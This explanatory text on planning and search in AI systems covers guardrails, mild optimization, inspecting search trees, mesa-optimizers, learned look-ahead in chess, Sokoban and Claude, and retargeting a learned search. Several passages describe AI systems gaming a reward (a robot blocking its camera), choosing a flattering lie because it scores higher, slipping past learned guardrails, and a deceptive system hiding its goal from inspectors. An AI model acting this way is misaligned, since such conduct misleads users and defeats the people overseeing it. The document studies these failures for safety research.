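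Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has proposed building whole AI systems around a planner of this kind. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes a system that predicts the results of its actions and searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. Some of the costs are built in, and training can't change them. In later talks he called built-in safety costs *guardrails*. V-JEPA 2 already plans by minimizing the distance to a goal photograph, so an engineer could add a cost for moving the robot arm quickly near a person. LeCun argues that such a system would be controllable by design, because it could only produce actions that fulfil its objectives within the guardrails.

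A penalty based on the predicted positions of the blocks would have stopped the trick that Armstrong's robot used, because obstructing the camera doesn't change how many blocks fall into the hole. But the designers could write that penalty only because they knew exactly what to count. Nobody can write a similar formula to detect deceiving a customer or harming a community, so a network would have to learn to recognize them, and a learned guardrail makes mistakes.

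Suppose a guardrail catches 999 of every 1,000 harmful plans, and the harmful plans score higher than the safe ones. A search that considers 10,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass, and it will choose one of them. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun's proposal leaves this part of the problem unsolved because it doesn't explain how to write built-in costs that would make a powerful system treat people well. A guardrail also checks only predicted results, so an error in the environment model can make a dangerous action look safe.

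### Mild optimization and its critics

In his 2021 discussion with Rohin Shah, Eliezer Yudkowsky mentioned changing the code of MCTS so that it performs "mild optimization" instead of searching as hard as its computing power allows, but he didn't describe a particular change. A programmer might have the search stop at the first plan that is good enough, or choose at random among the better moves at the root.

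Capping the score is another option, but it may not make the search mild. Suppose the camera robot gets no credit for any score above 5. The honest plan and the trick then tie if both are certain to reach 5. But if the honest plan has a 90% chance of reaching 5 and the trick has a 95% chance, a planner that maximizes its expected score will still block the camera.

Yudkowsky listed mild optimization with several other measures, including a penalty for large effects on the world and an alarm for unusual activity inside the network. He called them shallow ideas that he could produce in great quantity. After exploring them for a while, he decided not to write them up because he didn't think they could save the world.

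One of his reasons is that a useful system has to be powerful. He thinks somebody will eventually build a dangerous AI unless an earlier system does something drastic enough to prevent it. A search mild enough to be safe would probably be too weak to do that, and the technology would keep getting easier for others to develop.

He also expects safety measures to fail when a system moves from safe tasks, where it is too weak to do serious damage, to dangerous ones. Developers can test and correct it only on the safe tasks. In his view, the ability to plan will carry over to the dangerous tasks but the willingness to accept correction won't, and a failure there could kill everyone before anybody learns from it. He compares this to rocketry, where the forces are so large that the first few launches explode even after engineers have tried to control every detail.

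Shah agreed that guaranteeing safety would require solving the problems Yudkowsky raised, but he didn't agree that people would almost certainly die without that guarantee. He saw ways to survive that depended on luck but didn't seem as unlikely as the word "miracle" suggests.

The argument about new situations applies strongly to the learned parts of these methods, such as an imitation of human behaviour, a guardrail network or a measure of familiarity. It applies much less to the quantilizer's sampling rule, which is a few lines of code and works the same way on every task. Yudkowsky's complaint about weakness is more serious for that rule. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can reliably find a plan only if its generator would produce plans at least as good about once in 100 tries. Experiments with repeated sampling showed that this is often enough for fixing software bugs, but nobody knows whether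 it would be enough to cure a disease that no human researcher has been able to cure.

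## Inspecting and redirecting a search

Limits on search pressure make a bad choice less likely, but operators still need to know whether a particular plan is bad before they act on it. If the planner is an explicit search, they can look at the alternatives it considered and the numbers it used to choose among them.

### What a search tree contains

In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, the tree stores each move's prior, visit count and average result. An inspector can compare these numbers to separate the policy network's initial estimate from the results of the search. C had the lowest prior, 15%, but the highest average result, 0.8, so the program chose it for its results.

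An inspector can also find the program's expected line of play by following the most visited branch from each node in the tree. The later moves in that line rest on little evidence. If half the simulations at each node go to the most visited branch, only about 12 of 800 simulations are left after six moves.

Rejected plans can be just as informative. Suppose Armstrong's robot plans by tree search. Before the robot moves, its operators could open the branch in which a block covers the camera and see that it has a higher value than the honest plan. If the branch has few visits, they can make the program search it further.

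However, if C's average of 0.8 comes from a value network, the tree contains the network's outputs but not the reasons for them. Similarly, in a tree over text, a person can read every step of an argument and still not know why a reward model scored it highly.

The tree also has no information about plans the search never tried. When C's prior is 1%, C has no visits for the first 144 simulations, and until then its entry looks the same whether the move wins or loses the game. If a language model proposes five next steps, the tree has no entry for any other step. To find out what is missing, an inspector has to study the generator, for example by drawing many more samples from it.

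### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

Researchers can partly explain a network's scores by looking for familiar ideas in its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a position. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many correspondences between AlphaZero's activations and human chess concepts, although the program had never seen a human game. They looked only for concepts people already had, and they studied the network without its tree search.

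Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people did not have. Their method uses the search tree to find out what the network's activations mean:

1. They run AlphaZero's search from a position and take two lines of play from the tree, the one it chose and one with a lower value or fewer visits. They skip pairs that are almost equally good.
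2. They record the network's activations along both lines and look for a *concept vector*. This is a list of weights, most of them zero, that gives a higher weighted sum at every step of the chosen line than at the same step of the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, they look for a lower sum.
3. They test whether the concept can be taught. They take an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agrees with the final version on positions showing the concept, train it on some of those positions and test it on the rest.
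4. They test whether the concept is new, by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector better than patterns from human games do.

To illustrate the second step, suppose the network had only three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) after the chosen move and (1, 5, 3) after the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) would separate the two, because they give weighted sums of 2 and 1. A real layer has thousands of activations, so many sets of weights can separate a single pair of lines by accident. Schut and colleagues reduce this risk by adding more rejected lines that branch off at later moves.

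The teaching step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty step removed 27.1% of the remainder, so only about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

In one surviving example, a grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the opponent's king by drawing the pawn forward. Several moves later, AlphaZero's line gives up White's queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better, but would be losing if the pawn hadn't advanced.

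Schut and colleagues then tried to teach such concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
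| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The results are encouraging but weak. The study had no comparison group, and seeing several odd solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, so the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3.

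The study also shows that such an inspection takes a lot of work. World champions spent a long time on each puzzle, and even afterwards, Schut and colleagues could describe the concepts only loosely. They admit that the two puzzles they print for one concept have no obvious similarity. Their vectors separate good lines from bad ones, but this alone doesn't prove that the network uses the vectors to choose moves. For a reviewer who has to approve a machine's plans, the useful finding is that studying worked examples may help people follow plans they would not have thought of.

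### Writing the goal into the program

A system would be easier to inspect if its goal were a line of code. Developers usually use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) to turn a language model into an assistant, adjusting the model's weights so that it earns higher ratings from people or a reward model. The essay *Proposal* argues that RLHF makes the system's goal hard to understand, and suggests using MCTS instead.

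The system in the essay starts with a language model trained only to predict text. The system treats a conversation as a game that ends when the user gives a score, and it searches for messages that lead to a high score. The language model serves as the environment model by predicting the user's replies and the score.

The program searches over compressed messages because a search over words would mostly try gibberish. The compression gives likely messages short codes. A message with a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the model needs about ten binary digits, while a random string of letters might need hundreds. Even random digits decode into plausible text, so the search can find sensible messages quickly. On the user's turns, the program picks digits at random, which is the same as sampling replies from the model.

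This system's goal can be written in one sentence, but the search can only maximize the score that the model predicts. If the model predicts 8 out of 10 for an honest answer and 9 for a flattering lie, the program will lie. Writing the goal down makes this failure easier to foresee but doesn't prevent it. The search also plans across several messages, so it might use the first few to win the user's trust. The essay suggests that users could score each message separately, and the search could look only as far as the next score.

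The essay also doubts its own idea of telling the system that powerful aliens who care about humans will decide its reward. The language model would probably predict that the search program had produced this text, and nobody knows what it would predict after that. The essay leaves open how the model's properties affect the system's goal, and whether other agents could be hiding inside it.

Commenters disagreed about whether the idea was safe to try. One thought a working version would be dangerous, because people were lucky that language models were such poor agents. Another replied that the program navigates only text, not the real world. That restriction offers little protection if a person acts on the text or a developer connects the program to tools.

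One commenter made the more technical objection that RLHF already does something very similar. When developers penalize a model for diverging from its original distribution, training raises its score within what the commenter called an "improbability budget". The two methods can aim at similar outputs, but the tree search uses the score for every decision, whereas RLHF uses it in training and produces a network that may have learned to pursue something else. Another commenter liked the idea of a readable program around a language model but expected that a classical planner, which breaks a task into parts and calls the model for each one, would need much less computation than tree search.

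### A search that nobody wrote

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines the possibility that training produces a network with its own search and its own goal. The paper calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search, although the person who designed it was one.

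*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a trained network that is itself an optimizer a *mesa-optimizer*, and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*. Programmers don't write this objective. Training favours whatever objective produces good results on the training tasks, and several different ones may do so equally well. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It could have learned to go to doors or to go to red things. Both objectives give perfect results in training, but in a maze with a blue door and a red chair, an agent that learned to go to red things will skilfully navigate to the chair.

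A trained system may contain a search that its programmers don't know about, and that search may pursue the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that researchers understood very little about what makes training produce such systems. They also said it was unclear whether a network needs internal search to pursue a dangerous goal consistently, so a network without search isn't necessarily safe.

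"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by its internal computation, so researchers have to examine that computation to find out whether a network is one. A network is anticipating if it represents a future step and that representation influences the present step. To be searching, it must also produce alternatives and choose between them by some measure of success.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

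Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with a policy network and a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network alone, so any look-ahead it found had to come from the network's weights. The network processes each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model processes words, so researchers can examine its activations on any one square.

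The main technique was *activation patching*. The researchers ran the network on a chess puzzle and on a slightly altered copy in which the solution no longer worked. They then copied the activations on one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much less the network favoured the correct move. If those activations mattered to the network's choice, replacing them should make it favour that move less.

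In many positions, the damage was unusually large on the square where the player would move two turns later, after the opponent's reply. The researchers also found attention heads, parts of the network that pass information between squares, that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. They then trained a small network, called a *probe*, to predict the player's move after next from the activations. It was right 92% of the time in positions with a single clear best line.

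The network represents a future move, and changing that representation changes its present choice. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which they would call search. They also chose unusually complex positions, where look-ahead is most useful, and could not describe the algorithm behind the look-ahead.

A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), applied similar methods to a version of the network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It reports signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep and evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. The second result is closer to search, although a network can process two lines without comparing how good they are.

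Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override look-ahead in a chess network, so a correct solution that appears in the middle layers may be gone by the last one. An inspector who found that solution could still mispredict the network's move.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

The best evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. In 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play it by trial and error, without giving it an environment model or any search code. The network made several passes over the board before each move, and it solved more puzzles when given extra passes.

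Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for every square on the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these directions form a map of the network's plan. Over successive passes, paths on this map grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. To check that the network used this plan, the researchers altered its activations to represent a longer route than necessary, and the player usually took it.

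Taufeeque and colleagues had reported similar control over a Sokoban network in 2024. They also noticed that the player sometimes walked in circles before a hard decision, which gave the network more passes to plan. In 2025, they worked out part of how the network plans. Certain groups of activations store the direction in which the player will push a box from each square, and the weights between them extend a path one square at a time. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, so a different path can form.

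That goes well beyond anticipation, since the network builds partial plans, drops those that fail and replaces them, as a hand-coded search would. It is less clear whether the network has an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Its paths grow from the target squares, so the goal may be built into the weights that extend them, with no separate score for a person to read or change. The network is also tiny, with about 1.3 million parameters, and plays only one game.

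### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic looked for planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activations into *features*, patterns that tend to correspond to recognizable ideas. They then gave the model a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it".

Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The intended last word therefore influenced the words before it.

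The model clearly anticipated the ending and had two candidates available at once, but this isn't evidence that it drafted a line for each and compared them. It could have chosen between the two words by how likely each was as a rhyme. The researchers also said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and a result on couplets is weak evidence about how 2026 models plan long tasks.

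### Replacing the target of a learned search

If training does put a general-purpose search inside a network, developers might be able to redirect it. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes three steps: find the network's internal concept for what we want, such as the user's intention; find its search process; and rewire the search to aim at that concept. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

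The proposal assumes that the network has a usable concept of the desired goal and contains a search that can accept different goals. If both assumptions hold, Wentworth argues, retargeting completely removes the problem of a mismatch between the training objective and the one the network learned, because developers set the network's objective directly.

He lists several difficulties. Developers would probably have to build the target from the network's concepts, since the network may not already have a single concept that fits. They might also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a partly formed search with a bad goal could cause trouble. The problem of choosing the right target remains unsolved, and he wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. A commenter added that a deceptive system might disguise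 its goal from the people inspecting it.

Rohin Shah thought the idea was a good baseline but expected the second assumption to fail. He also preferred methods that still work with poor inspection tools. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, one could point out that the other's network seems to be computing something about pathogens. That would be useful even if nobody had found a search process, but retargeting can't use such partial knowledge.

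### Whether the plans follow the target

Shah's main objection was about the generator. A network that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but most of the work would then be in proposing them, and changing the target would change only which of those plans the network selects.

Whether a search can be redirected to a new goal depends heavily on how many proposals it compares. Suppose a generator has adapted so closely to its old goal that only one proposal in 100,000 suits the new one. A system that compares ten plans will find a suitable one 0.01% of the time, while a system that compares a million will almost always find one. If only one proposal in a billion is suitable, the system that compares a million will find one only 0.1% of the time.

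Wentworth answered that Shah was picturing search as guessing and checking, and that a planner can instead use problem relaxation to generate shortcuts that serve many goals. Shah replied that a powerful planner would need far more specialized shortcuts than that.

They then discovered they had been imagining different systems. Shah had pictured a network that is one large search with a single fixed goal, and he expected training to fill that network with shortcuts for the goal. Wentworth had pictured a network that repeatedly calls a search routine on smaller problems. He would replace only the goal of the outermost call and let the network set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a network could work this way and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. But he still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor part.

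Wentworth and Shah both used people as a test case. Wentworth pointed to a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and organizing weekly events. He argued that someone who can do all that must have a search that accepts new goals. He conceded that most people act from habit most of the time, but said that a person whose search had one fixed target would behave very differently from a normal human. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult, even with full access to the brain.

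Another commenter illustrated the objection with the chess engine Stockfish. Engineers could in principle point its search routine at a goal other than winning, such as keeping as many pawns as possible. But they would have to rebuild its evaluations, which estimate who will win, and its tables of solved endgames, which record only wins, draws and losses. He thought specialized shortcuts make a system many times faster, as a good sorting algorithm is compared with shuffling a list until it happens to be in order, so a retargeted system would be far weaker than rivals trained for their goals from the start.

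AlphaZero's design supports this objection. Suppose engineers change the rule that scores finished games so that it counts pawns. A search early in the game seldom reaches the end, so nearly all of its scores still come from a value network that predicts wins, and the new rule would hardly affect which move it chooses. The policy network may also give low priors to moves that are good only under the new rule. The engineers would have to retrain both networks for the new goal.

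Wentworth answered that very specialized systems won't be general AI, and he expects most of the danger to come from general AI. A third participant thought a retargeted general system could be good enough despite being inefficient, provided developers retargeted all the relevant systems and left no stronger rival. The Stockfish commenter expected the lost efficiency to matter even under moderate competition.

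*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tests a simple form of retargeting on a network that guides a mouse to cheese. Eleven groups of activations in the network track the cheese's location, and editing them could often make the mouse head for a place with no cheese. Control was partial because the network stored the location in several places and had other goals as well. The result shows that a learned goal can be redirected even without evidence that the network performs a search.

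Moving the cheese is also the easy case, because everything the network knows about walls and corridors still applies. A delivery robot likewise needs no new shortcuts for a new address, but it may need them if engineers change how it judges routes. Suppose they retarget the robot from saving time to avoiding pedestrians, but its generator has learned to propose only fast routes. If all five proposals cross the playground, the robot will cross it too, and an inspector who checks only the target will find nothing wrong.
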